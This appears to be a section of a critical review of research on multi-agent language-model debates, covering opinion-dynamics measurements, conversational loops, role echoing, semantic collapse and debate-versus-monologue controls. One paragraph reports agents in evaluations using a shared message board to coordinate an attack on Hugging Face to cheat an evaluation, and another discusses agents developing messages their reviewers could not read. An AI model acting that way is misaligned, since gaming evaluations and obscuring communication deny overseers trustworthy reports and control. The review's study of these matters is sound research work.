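The simulation used three kinds of agent. Listening agents only pass on the human-written posts that the simulation started with. "Narrow" authors write with a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.5, so they stick to the most probable words. "Creative" authors use 1.4 and 0.95, which allows far less probable words and more digressions. Four rules and three kinds of agent make 12 combinations, and Betz ran each 150 times, for 1,800 runs in total.

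### Polarisation and consensus

Betz described where the agents ended up by looking for clusters, meaning groups of at least three agents whose opinions stayed close together over the last three steps. When more than 90% of the agents were in clusters, he called the outcome full consensus if there was one cluster and bipolarisation if there were two.

| Agents | Share of agents in a cluster | Clusters per run | Bipolarisation | Full consensus |
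|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening, random rule | 6% | about 0.3 | none | none |
| Listening, homophily | over 70% | 1.65 | fairly common | fairly common |
| Creative, any rule | 30–60% | about 1.5–2 | up to 5% of runs | under 2% of runs |
| Narrow, any rule | over 90% | about 1 | frequent | over 70% of runs |

Listening agents behaved roughly as the older models predict. They rarely formed clusters under the random rule and formed many more under the other three. Betz concludes that homophily and confirmation bias both lead to bipolarisation, in line with Mäs and Flache and with Singer's group. His results don't show this for confirmation bias. He reports very few cases of bipolarisation under that rule, and it produced the strongest overall agreement of any rule for listening agents. Betz notes that these runs had not settled after 150 steps, so the agents might have polarised later.

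Once the agents wrote their own posts, the updating rules mattered much less than the settings for generating text. Narrow authors usually reached full consensus under every rule, while creative authors hardly ever did. Differences of opinion among narrow authors were about a tenth as large as those among listeners. Betz suggests that writing creates a feedback loop, in which an agent writes a post that fits its perspective, other agents adopt it, and their perspectives become more alike. Creative authors keep disturbing this process with unexpected posts. He concludes that the older models leave out something important, because their agents can only pass on a fixed stock of reasons.

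He also varied the number of agents, the number of posts they could hold, the opinion distance for bounded confidence and the strength of homophily. The general pattern stayed the same, though larger groups of listening agents, for instance, reached consensus more often and split less often under homophily and confirmation bias.

The word "bipolarisation" suggests more disagreement than its definition requires, though. Two clusters count as bipolarised even if both favour legalisation and one favours it only slightly more. This may explain why narrow authors often bipolarised while disagreeing so little.

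The results for listening agents are useful for studying polarisation, but they are weak evidence about GPT-2, because it writes nothing in those runs and only supplies the opinion scores. Betz doesn't discuss this limitation. Mäs and Flache got polarisation from agents that understand nothing, and a measure as crude as counting pro posts would probably have produced it in Betz's simulation too.

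The consensus among narrow authors could also have arisen without persuasion, because Betz's feedback loop doesn't require any agent to find an argument convincing. If 20 copies of one model write only the most obvious things about the same few posts, their perspectives will fill up with similar sentences, and the program will then compute similar opinions for all of them.

There is better evidence that the conversations stayed on the topic. Average pertinence rose when agents began to write, which means their posts were less relevant to the central claims than the human ones, but it stayed below 20. Creative authors did slightly better than narrow ones, which surprised Betz. However, the program gave the agents a lot of help by naming the topic at the start of every prompt and again at the end of every prompt for a new post. The prompt used to measure pertinence also opened with the topic,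 which by itself should make claims about drugs more probable.

### How agent 8 changed its mind

Betz follows one agent, number 8, through part of a run with creative authors and bounded confidence, because averages over 150 runs can't show whether an opinion changed for a good reason. He uses the case to illustrate the simulation and to show that one can interpret the agent's changes of opinion as "reasonable belief revision". He says the case isn't meant to be representative.

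Agent 8 starts out with a strongly pro opinion of 0.8 and swings to the other side between steps 12 and 20. Betz examines two of these steps in detail:

| Step | Opinion | Posts removed since the previous step | Posts added since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.64 | | |
| 18 | 0.54 | Addiction treatment is expensive, and all drugs should be legal; sales should be limited to adults | Legalisation will lead to vendettas and violent crime; most federal prisoners are there for drug crimes |
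| 19 | 0.49 | Legalising date-rape drugs could lead to more education about the issue; people should be free to ingest what they like | Cocaine is addictive, and legalisation is a really bad idea; overdosing is easy |

Betz counts six posts in favour of legalisation and no clear reason against it in the agent's perspective at step 17. At step 18, a gloomy prediction about crime is added. The statistic about prisoners could support either side, but Betz thinks it reinforces the gloom here because it comes right after the post about violent crime. At step 19, two more posts against legalisation appear and two in favour disappear. The last four of the eight posts are now against legalisation, and the order of the text in a prompt affects what a language model predicts. Betz therefore finds the fall in the agent's opinion quite sensible.

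The change in GPT-2's scores looks sensible, since someone who read only the eight posts at step 17 and then the eight at step 19 would probably also say that the balance had shifted against legalisation. If the scores follow that shift because of what the posts mean, the model can at least tell which side a set of arguments is on. Recognising that "it's easy to overdose" counts against legalisation requires some knowledge of drugs and of what people want from drug laws.

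### Why the episode is weaker evidence than it looks

Agent 8 had written both posts that arrived at step 18. It had just written the one about vendettas, and it had written the one about prisoners earlier, forgotten it, and got it back from another agent. So the larger of the two drops, from 0.64 to 0.54, happened without any new argument from another agent. It isn't an example of one agent persuading another, but it fits Betz's remark that one can also read the simulation as a single agent's self-talk.

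The post about vendettas is also odd because it argues against legalisation, even though Agent 8's prompt contained mostly arguments for it, followed by a statement of agreement with them. People do think of objections to their own views, but GPT-2 samples the posts of creative authors at a high temperature, so an unlucky draw of words would explain the post equally well.

That one post may then have changed which agents' posts agent 8 received. Bounded confidence limits an agent to peers whose opinions are less than 0.04 from its own. At an opinion of 0.64, agent 8 could only receive posts from agents between 0.60 and 0.68. After its opinion dropped to 0.54, it could only receive posts from agents between 0.50 and 0.58, and these included the posts about cocaine and overdoses. The program's rule therefore partly caused behaviour that a reader might credit to the agent's judgement.

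The program also controlled what the agents forgot. The argument that people should be free to ingest what they like disappeared from agent 8's perspective without the agent ever rejecting it. A person who revises a belief normally weighs a new reason against the old ones, whereas half of agent 8's posts were replaced within two steps. Betz acknowledges that his agents have a limited view of the evidence, and that losing pro posts prepared the way for the change. But an opinion that changes because the program deleted the reasons for it is a poor example of reasonable revision.

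The sentence about agreeing with one's peers is also a problem. It comes before every measurement, so the program measures what someone who more or less agrees with the posts would conclude. An agent that thought the posts were terrible would have no way to show it. Responding to reasons includes both recognizing which side a set of arguments supports and noticing when an argument is bad, and this prompt leaves little room for the latter.

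Betz's interpretation is also rather flexible, since he says that the post about prisoners can support either side. If the opinion had risen at step 18, one could just as easily have called that change reasonable by arguing that the post showed how many people go to prison for nonviolent crimes. Betz knew the scores before he explained them, so a better test would be to ask readers who have seen the posts but not the scores which way the opinion should move.

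Choosing a single episode makes this problem worse. The main experiment alone produced 36,000 opinion histories, 20 in each of 1,800 runs, and even a program that assigned opinions almost arbitrarily would produce some that made sense. Betz is open about the choice, and he calls for runs on other topics and with varied prompts, which would show whether the measure works outside this one debate.

### Could echoed words have moved the measure?

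Language models tend to repeat words from their input. If a post contains words from one of the fixed claims, the model may assign that claim a higher probability even if the post gives no reason to believe it. The program would record this as a change of opinion. The repeated words would then be a superficial cue, as "not" was in Niven and Kao's test.

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in five models, including GPT-2 XL. They gave a model a sentence to complete, such as one about which continent Greece is in, and put other text before it. Words from the added text became more probable as the answer, even when that text was a single random word such as "Promotion". The added text could make these words 10 to 100 times more probable, from a starting probability that was usually between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000.

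The effect also exists for whole sentences. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured it in 26 models using the average log-probability per token, which is the negative logarithm of perplexity. Some of their sentences were opinions on questions from the World Values Survey. In the Qwen3 family, putting a supportive opinion into the prompt raised that sentence's average log-probability by 3.91 in the smallest model and 3.35 in the largest, which divides its perplexity by about 50 and 29 respectively. The opposite opinion on the same question also became more probable, but its perplexity fell only by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.7, depending on the model.

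Now consider the post about addiction treatment, which agent 8 lost at step 18. Its second sentence is "I believe all drugs should be legal." One of Betz's example claims for the pro side is "All drugs should be legal." If he used that claim in the run, the program removed a near copy of a sentence it was measuring, just as the opinion dropped by 0.10. (The post's actual reason, that professional treatment is expensive, hardly supports legalisation anyway.)

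The echo wouldn't have to be large to account for a drop in opinion from 0.64 to 0.54. At 0.64, the con claims have 1.78 times the perplexity of the pro claims, and at 0.54 they have 1.17 times. If the con side is unchanged, the average perplexity of the pro claims has to rise by about half for this drop. With two pro claims that would be equally probable without the echo, losing it only has to roughly triple the perplexity of one of them. The perplexity of Liu and Chu's sentences changed by a factor of about 30 or more.

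This doesn't prove that an echo caused the drop. Liu and Chu didn't test GPT-2, and they placed a single sentence in front of a short question. The post about treatment was the first of eight, so it was the furthest from the measured claim, which may weaken the effect. The new post about violent crime could also have lowered the opinion, as Betz supposes. We can't separate these causes, because the program removed one post and added the other at the same step.

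Some features of Betz's design count against the idea that the agents' measured opinions merely echo the wording of posts. "All drugs should be legal" and "No drugs should be legal" differ in only one word, so a post that makes "drugs" and "legal" more probable makes both claims more probable, and much of the effect cancels out in the formula. The verdict in Betz's example calls legalisation a "pretty good idea", which isn't the wording of any of his example claims, and half of the starting posts had no added verdict. When agents wrote posts, a repetition penalty also discouraged them from copying one another word for word, though it played no part in measuring opinions.

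The second drop in the episode, from 0.54 to 0.49, is harder to explain by copied words. Neither the two posts that disappeared nor the new ones contained any of the example claims. The post about cocaine ended by calling legalisation "a really bad idea", so GPT-2 may have responded to that verdict and not to the reason given for it. But even that requires connecting "a really bad idea" with a claim that drugs should be illegal, which goes beyond repeating words.

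Research on echoes also shows that meaning has some influence. In Kukreja, Sah and colleagues' *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), Pythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter model close in size to GPT-2 XL, raised the score of a misleading word by 4.27 points when the preceding text was about a related fact, but by only 2.37 points when the text was irrelevant. The model therefore wasn't just copying words mechanically, but it wasn't reasoning either, since the related text made a wrong answer more probable.

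GPT-2 may have been doing at least three things: repeating words, following explicit verdicts, or recognising which side a reason supports. Only the last would justify crediting it with a minimal ability to process reasons, and even that wouldn't show that it can tell strong reasons from weak ones. The second drop is some evidence that GPT-2 did more than repeat words. Repetition seems to me at least as good an explanation of the first drop as the one Betz gives.

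One could test this without running new debates, because Betz published the simulated conversations along with *ada inspect*, an app for browsing them. A researcher could delete every sentence that states a verdict, reword the fixed claims so that they share as few words as possible with the posts, and compute the opinions again. Shuffling the words within each post would also help, because it destroys the argument but keeps the vocabulary. If agent 8's opinion still fell after the shuffling, the argument about violent crime can't have caused the fall.

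## How long can models keep a sensible conversation going on their own?

Betz's agents kept writing about drugs for 150 steps, but a program helped them by naming the topic in every prompt. A conversation can also be "self-sustaining" in other ways. The weakest is that text keeps coming, which any loop that calls a language model ensures. Stronger senses require that each turn make sense and fit what came before, that speakers keep their roles (an agent arguing against a proposal doesn't suddenly start listing its benefits), or that later turns keep adding new ideas.

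Two agents can stay in their roles but run out of ideas, exchanging the same polite sentence a thousand times, or they can have plenty of ideas but change the subject at every turn and never hold a real conversation. Researchers have mostly measured one of these properties at a time, in set-ups so different that their results are hard to compare.

### Conversations that fall into loops

The most obvious failure of coherence is repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, and gave them an opening sentence and no instructions. Each model continued the other's latest output for 25 turns. The researchers used 50 opening sentences from sources such as novels, news articles and scientific papers, and 35 of the conversations fell into a loop. One of these started with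 a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended as a list of local places the speaker likes to visit, including the grocery store, the pharmacy and the post office. Some of the other 15 conversations jumped to unrelated material such as computer code.

Loops are hard to leave once they start, so if the chance of entering one were constant at just under 5% per turn, 70% of conversations would be stuck in one within 25 turns.

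The set-up made loops very likely, though. Each model could write at most 50 tokens at a time, or roughly 40 words, and the other model received only those words as input. With so little context, a model can't detect that it is repeating a point from three turns earlier. If the 40 words are a list, the most probable continuation is more of the list. Betz's agents ran on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, but they had up to eight posts as input and a repetition penalty. These differences in set-up may explain why their conversations stayed more coherent.

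Free conversations between newer models have also deteriorated in other ways. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and safety, describes conversations between two instances of the model with little or no instruction. Nearly all turned to consciousness and the models' own existence, and most then moved on to gratitude and spiritual themes. By the thirtieth turn, many contained strings of emoji or blank space. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It was rarer when the models had a task or role, but still appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of those test conversations.

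A conversation between models can stop being sensible even when each turn is a reasonable reply to the one before. Warm thanks are a reasonable reply to warm thanks, for example, but if each reply is a little warmer than the last, the conversation can end in a string of emoji after thirty turns. Checking each reply only against the previous turn would miss this problem.

Some conversations also go on longer than they should. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) asked a "designer" agent and a "programmer" agent to write a small game based on Fibonacci numbers, and allowed them up to 10,000 iterations. Of the 12 pairs of models, only the pair made up of two copies of DeepSeek-R1 produced a correct program at the start and kept it to the end. Some agents repeated themselves, switched to another language or said goodbye.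 Two human programmers would have stopped once the game worked. Saying goodbye at that point is sensible, so length alone is a poor measure of how well the agents are doing.

### Agents that take over their partner's role

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied whether agents keep their roles in more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent bargaining over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own private instructions and goals. In one conversation, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent then accepted. The researchers call this echoing, which means that an agent abandons its role and speaks or decides as its partner would.

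Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Models that reason at length before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, and other models in 37.7%. Extra reasoning made no difference, with rates of 32.7% at the lowest effort setting and 32.9% at the highest. Prompts telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue made echoing less common but didn't stop it. Requiring structured replies at selected points worked better and brought the rate down to 9%.

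The lowest echoing rates are uncertain because another language model did the counting, and it disagreed with human readers on 9% of a sample of 150 conversations. A measured rate of 9% could consist largely of such errors, but rates of 30% or more can't easily be explained this way.

About 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only among these. In many of them, one of the negotiators had changed sides along the way. An outside observer could easily have missed this because the models kept talking and still reached a deal.

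Customers echoed more often than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may emphasise the role of a business serving somebody. If so, the customer agents were reverting to that role, and debaters might echo less, since neither side of a debate resembles customer service. That needs testing, because echoing would be especially misleading in a debate. If the agent opposing the street closure starts to praise it at turn seven, a reader will think the other agent has persuaded it, when it may only be echoing.

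Role-keeping also seems to be a poor guide to general ability. GPT-5 had the lowest average echoing rate among the reasoning models, but Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B echoed in only 11.5% of its conversations, less than many larger and stronger models. So a model can fail this part of the test for reasons that have little to do with how well it handles arguments.

### New words without new ideas

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of whether new ideas keep appearing. In its basic set-up, three copies of one model talk to each other with no topic, task or goal. The agents speak in random order in each round, using at most 200 tokens per turn. Another model decides whether an utterance addresses the other agents, and if it does, they react to it. The agents see the recent conversation and some older passages retrieved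 from a database, but nothing from outside. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each, for 1,000 rounds each time.

To compare meanings, they used embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and one can picture it as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts with arrows $a$ and $b$ depends on the angle between them:

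$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Kong and colleagues divided each run into blocks of ten rounds, computed an embedding for each block, and combined several measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Result over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | Each block with the first block of the same run | Levels off; 0.192 on average in the last 500 rounds |
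| Step size | Each block with the one before it | Settles after early changes |
| Distance between runs | The same block in separate runs of one model | Stays low |
| Vendi score | Passages within the same stretch of text | Falls by 0.020 |
| Vocabulary | All the different words used so far | Keeps growing |

A distance of 0.192 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees. After hundreds of rounds, the agents were still discussing subjects fairly close to those they had started with. The number is hard to judge on its own, because a block can contain thousands of words and a single embedding of that much text probably blurs many of the differences within it. A conversation could also stay at the same distance from its starting point while moving among quite different subjects.

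The Vendi score helps with this second problem because it measures how much the passages differ from one another. It is the estimated number of distinct meanings in a set of passages, divided by the number of passages. Twenty passages with the same meaning score 1/20, or 0.05, and twenty completely unrelated ones score 1. The score fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the runs (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). For twenty passages, that is a loss of less than half a distinct meaning.

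The models' conversations narrowed only slightly, and the gap between models and people was far larger. Kong and colleagues compared six open-ended Reddit discussions with model-written discussions on the same topics, using 20,000 tokens of each. The human discussions had an average distance from the start that was 0.140 greater and a Vendi score that was 0.313 higher, or about six more distinct meanings in every twenty passages. These figures suggest that the models' conversations covered a narrow range almost from the beginning, rather than starting rich and gradually becoming poor, as the word "collapse" implies.

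The human comparison has its own limits. It used four models, which didn't include GPT-5.6-Terra or Claude Sonnet 5. Reddit users read the news, go to work and talk to other people between posts, while the agents were cut off from the world. And a thread full of jokes and digressions would count as more varied than a careful argument about one question, so the wider range of the human discussions doesn't show that they were better.

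Meanwhile, the agents' vocabulary kept growing. In the last 200 rounds, they were still introducing about 0.70 new words per 100, twice as many as if words had been drawn at random according to how often each appeared in the run. These new words might lead a reader to think that the conversation was progressing.

### Thirteen remedies and one agent alone

Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to widen the conversations, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. They changed the temperature, length limit, prompts and memory. They mixed different models, added more agents, switched to other scaffolds and injected random noise every 30 rounds. They also used models with weaker safety training, and altered one model's internal activity to make it less likely to agree. None of this reliably made the agents range more widely within a conversation.

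Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36-fold, but the average distance of its output from the start dropped from 0.15 to 0.02. This is probably because an embedding program represents different jumbles of words similarly. A model trained to produce more varied output learned to repeat nonsense, with different nonsense in each run, so the runs looked further apart.

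These two cases also show that a small distance may come from a focused conversation or from gibberish, and that a large distance between runs may come from fresh ideas or from several kinds of gibberish. Kong and colleagues recognised the nonsense by reading the transcripts. Their main measures don't test coherence, so the study gives no reason to think that the ordinary conversations stopped making sense.

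The failure of the 13 remedies is not entirely conclusive. Most conditions had only three runs per model, which makes a moderate improvement hard to detect. Several remedies were tried on only one older or smaller model, and none were tried on GPT-5.6-Terra or Claude Sonnet 5. Random noise is also a poor substitute for new information, and adding a newspaper article every 30 rounds would have been a more interesting test. The researchers call for work on how human input and outside data affect the pattern.

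When a single model kept reading and extending its own text, the text's distance from the start also rose early and then levelled off. The levelling off therefore doesn't require conversation, which is the most important result for Betz's argument. Vocabulary stayed low when one agent talked to itself and was larger with several agents, but the range of meanings didn't consistently grow with it.

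Kong and colleagues suggest that the models get stuck because they keep copying from their own earlier text. They searched Llama-3-8B for components that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and make whatever followed them more probable. In 61% of 759 cases where these components were active, the model's top prediction was the earlier continuation. This resembles the echo effect that may have influenced Betz's opinion scores, except that here the repetition builds up over hundreds of rounds. Reducing the model's tendency to agree didn't help, which counts against the idea that the agents are just too agreeable. The explanation remains tentative because the evidence from inside the network covers only one small, older model.

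The models didn't all become alike, either. A program trained to recognise the five models by their writing could still identify GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 almost perfectly over 1,000 rounds. In a separate analysis of four models, three became emotionally warmer over time, while GPT-5.6-Luna became more detached. All four asked more questions and made fewer statements. Claude's turn towards spiritual themes may be one example of a wider tendency for each model to drift in its own direction.

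### Sixteen days in a simulated town

Agents that have work to do and news to read might avoid this narrowing. The company Emergence built Emergence World, a platform where agents hold roles, earn money, vote and use the web. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes a run with 80 agents in eight worlds over 16 days. Seven worlds each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth mixed them. The scaffold called the models more than 850,000 times, or about 660 times per agent per day. The agents kept producing text, but they received live weather and real news, so their conversations weren't self-sustaining in Betz's sense.

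The agents began to use expressions that nobody had given them. In the mixed world, "cold read" came to mean a check by someone with no stake in the outcome, and the expression appeared 1,472 times. In the first days, people reviewing the messages couldn't understand about 55% of those from Gemini agents, 50% from OpenAI's and over 40% from Claude's, according to SmarterArticles, while messages from Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly readable. The full transcripts weren't yet public in September 2026, so outsiders couldn't check these figures.

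A message that an outsider can't follow may still be coherent, like a doctor's note full of abbreviations that patients don't understand. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that some of the messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. Only the last kind is incoherent, and the percentages don't separate it from the others. Baronchelli also notes that the agents haven't been shown to invent a whole new language or to hide their meaning on purpose.

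One way to tell a private code from empty jargon is to see whether a newcomer can learn it, since nobody could learn to use meaningless noise. *GlossoGen* (2026) tested this with agents that handled simulated emergencies. The agents had different information and a limited budget for messages, and under the right conditions they developed languages that people couldn't read. These languages had regular rules for forming new expressions, and new agents could learn them, sometimes even agents running on models too weak to create such a language themselves.

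We can also test whether a conversation makes sense by looking at what it achieves. Baronchelli describes an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood into agents that discovered a shared message board during OpenAI's evaluations. The agents used it to share files, reserve resources and leave messages for one another, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after others had impersonated them. They also used it to organise an attack on the company Hugging Face, in the hope of cheating on an evaluation. This coordination would have been very difficult if the messages hadn't made sense. The behaviour is alarming, but it is stronger evidence of coherence than any rating of how sensible a transcript sounds.

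New expressions are weaker evidence of new ideas. "Cold read" is a new name for independent review, an idea that was certainly in the models' training data. A shared word can also spread without much understanding. In a 2006 model by Baronchelli and colleagues, very simple agents could settle on a common word by proposing names and learning from each encounter. The growing vocabulary in Kong and colleagues' runs and the new terms in Emergence World could both have come from a limited stock of ideas.

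It is also unclear how far these results generalise, because Emergence ran each world only once. Fortune (2026) reported that in an earlier 15-day experiment, the Claude world became a largely stable democracy without crime, while the Grok world had 183 crimes and died out within four days. A second run of each might have turned out differently.

### How demanding is the test?

Suppose two agents spend an hour debating whether to close the main street to cars, and talk about traffic, shops and the school throughout. Their conversation would probably look narrow on Kong and colleagues' main measure, because the last ten minutes would be close in meaning to the first ten. The same closeness would be a success on Betz's measure of topic. A debate is supposed to be narrow in this sense, while agents with no topic face a different task. Having a question to settle might make agents less likely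 to drift, but it would also give them less to say.

In a debate, the arguments need to advance. The objection that cars would move to Mill Lane is an important new point, but it contains mostly the same words and concerns as the argument before it, so it would barely change an embedding of thousands of words. Nobody has counted new arguments per turn in the long runs described here, so the experiments don't show how long models can debate one question before they start repeating themselves.

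People would also run out of new things to say. A jury that has talked for three days without new evidence will mostly repeat itself. Kong and colleagues mention disagreement, encounters with unfamiliar ideas and new experiences as sources of variety for human groups, and isolating a group removes most of these. Without a comparison between models and equally isolated people, we can't treat the levelling off as a special weakness of language models.

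This makes the failures somewhat less telling, but it also weakens Betz's suggestion. A test is useful evidence of an ability if systems that have the ability tend to pass and others tend to fail. Keeping a role doesn't fit this well, since a small Llama model did it better than many stronger models and extra reasoning didn't help. Avoiding semantic collapse doesn't fit well either, since Kong and colleagues found no sign that collapse was weaker in more capable models, and the mere length of a conversation is even weaker evidence.

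Coherence with a purpose is a better candidate for a capacity that these conversations reveal. Short benchmark questions barely test whether an agent can answer the latest objection, remember what it conceded ten turns ago and avoid repeating itself. The two base models with a 40-word memory couldn't do this for long, and the agents on the message board evidently could do something like it. But these cases differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from their memory, tools and goals.

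A fairer experiment would give two agents opposite sides of one question, the full transcript and permission to stop. Pairs of people in a room without phones would debate under the same conditions. Readers could mark which turns answer the previous one and which contain a new argument. If the agents ran out of new arguments at turn 15 and the people at turn 20, what either of them said at turn 1,000 would matter very little.

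## Do the agents change their minds because of what the others say?

Betz's argument requires agents to adjust their opinions because of the reasons they hear, but agents can exchange coherent, relevant turns without affecting one another's opinions. Agent 8's reversal couldn't show that the others' reasons changed its opinion, because Betz had no comparison run in which the agent heard nobody else. Chaemin Jang and colleagues made that comparison with much newer models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*.

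### Debates without the other debaters

The agents play South Korean citizens, each with an age, sex, region, education, occupation and short life story. The debate topics come from two national surveys. One question is whether to solve environmental problems mainly through stronger penalties or through voluntary efforts by citizens and firms. Each agent first picks one of the two positions in private. The program then groups six agents, three from each side. Each agent speaks once per round for three rounds, in random order and in two to four sentences, and sees the full transcript each time.

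After every round, the program prompts each agent for the position it is now closer to. The answer never enters the conversation, so the other agents can't react to it. Jang and colleagues ran six models this way, including GPT-6-sol, Claude-Haiku-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1-mini, all with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

The debates looked lively. Between 35 and 50% of the agents changed sides, and by the third round about 94% of GPT-6-sol's turns answered a specific earlier point. But the researchers also ran the same agents as sealed monologues, with the same private surveys but the others' turns hidden. The table gives the results for GPT-6-sol, averaged over 20 rooms per question. Every room started with three agents on each side. (An eighth question dropped out because too few agents chose one of its positions.)

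| Position A, with its rival | Agents choosing A before any debate | On A after debate (of 6) | On A after monologue (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 90% | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties, not voluntary efforts | 43% | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Flood and heat protection before renewables | 97% | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable technology before recycling | 12% | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 79% | 5.55 | 5.80 |
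| Tax benefits, not cash, for families | 11% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier housing loans before reserved homes | 98% | 5.70 | 5.55 |

The last two columns are nearly the same. In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was reliably smaller than half an agent per room. In the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash, it may have been larger. Agents also changed sides almost as often when they heard nobody else (39–44% in monologues, compared with 41–50% in debates).

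*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) applies the same logic to groups of ten agents discussing subsidies for electric cars. It counts an agent's drift in opinion as social only to the extent that it exceeds the drift that occurs without discussion.

### Why an agent changes sides on its own

Some of the changes are noise. When Jang and colleagues asked the survey question again without letting the agents speak, 16% of the answers changed overall, with rates from 5% to 30% depending on the model. Noise can't be the main cause, though, because the rooms where agents didn't speak stayed close to their even split.

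A more likely cause is that nobody tells the agents how they answered the first survey. A person would remember having just chosen "voluntary efforts". The agent's first speaking prompt contains its profile, the question, the two positions and a request for its view. If the model usually argues for the other position when given such a profile, it may well do so here, regardless of its first answer. The next survey prompt includes what the agent said, and the model answers in line with it. The agent then counts as having changed its mind, although the same model only gave different outputs to two prompts.

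The experiments with restated positions fit this explanation. When the researchers added one line to the first speaking prompt telling the agent which side it supports, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero. In the other models, it fell from 40–49% to 1–15%.

In a further run with GPT-6-sol, agents opened by arguing for their assigned side, and none changed sides. Hiding an ally's turns from the survey prompt made no difference, but hiding the agent's own turns brought the share of changes back up to 47%. So the measured stance depends heavily on what the agent has already written, much as Betz's opinion scores may have depended on the wording of the posts.

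Jang and colleagues point out that a model may take "You support this side" as an instruction, so a model that keeps its position in these runs isn't necessarily being stubborn. A student in a debating competition doesn't switch sides halfway through either. The amount of opinion change in a simulated debate can therefore depend on a single line of the prompt.

### The trace that the others left

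Averages can hide differences between individual rooms, so the researchers also compared each debate with the monologues of the same six agents. They then subtracted the difference between two runs of the same monologue, which comes from chance alone. This left a difference of 0.32 agents per room for GPT-6-sol, and the effect was clear for five of the six models.

Most of GPT-6-sol's effect came from the question about penalties, the only one on which its agents disagreed much to begin with. Hearing the other agents shifted the result there by 1.2 agents, or about one in six. The shift was much smaller on the other questions, where at least 79% of the agents had preferred the same side from the start. This is the best evidence in the study that agents influence each other, but they could have been reacting to an argument, the number of agents on each side or a phrase that kept coming up.

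The sealed monologue also has a weakness as a test of reasoning. All six agents run on the same model, so an agent that hears nobody can often come up with the arguments the others would have made. If it writes down an objection to its own view and is persuaded by it, its stance has changed for a reason that no other agent supplied. Jang and colleagues mention this kind of self-persuasion as one possible explanation of their results. Their control shows that agents can change their stance without hearing each other, but testing whether reasons matter requires changing the reasons.

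Reading the transcripts wouldn't have revealed any of this. Two other models, Claude-Opus-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-pro, rated the turns on scales that political scientists use for real deliberation. They compared ordinary rooms, where 47% of the agents changed sides, with rooms where nobody did because the agents had a fixed starting position:

| Measure | Rooms with changes | Rooms without changes |
|---|---|---|
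| Quality of justification (0–3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Appeal to the common good (0–2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect for others (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Turns that answer an earlier point | 85% | 96% |
| Agents that give reasons for both sides | 61% | 86% |

Sealed monologues even scored slightly higher than debates on justification, at 2.15 against 1.95. These scores are rough, since two of the researchers rated 105 turns by hand and hardly agreed on justification (0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, we can't tell from a high rating whether any of the agents were open to persuasion.

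### A comparison with real citizens

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents per model from the records of real survey respondents, matched to the panel by initial opinion, sex and age. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage of those who took a side who favoured resuming construction.

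| | At the start | After reading the arguments | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

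All six models ended with a majority against the reactors, while the real panel recommended resuming. The models could state the panel's decision when asked directly, but recall of it doesn't explain the mismatch, because giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

The percentages make the real citizens' views look more stable than they were, because they leave out the undecided. The share of the panel with no view fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, and support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel. The real session also lasted three days and included experts, moderators and time for questions, which three rounds of short statements can't replace.

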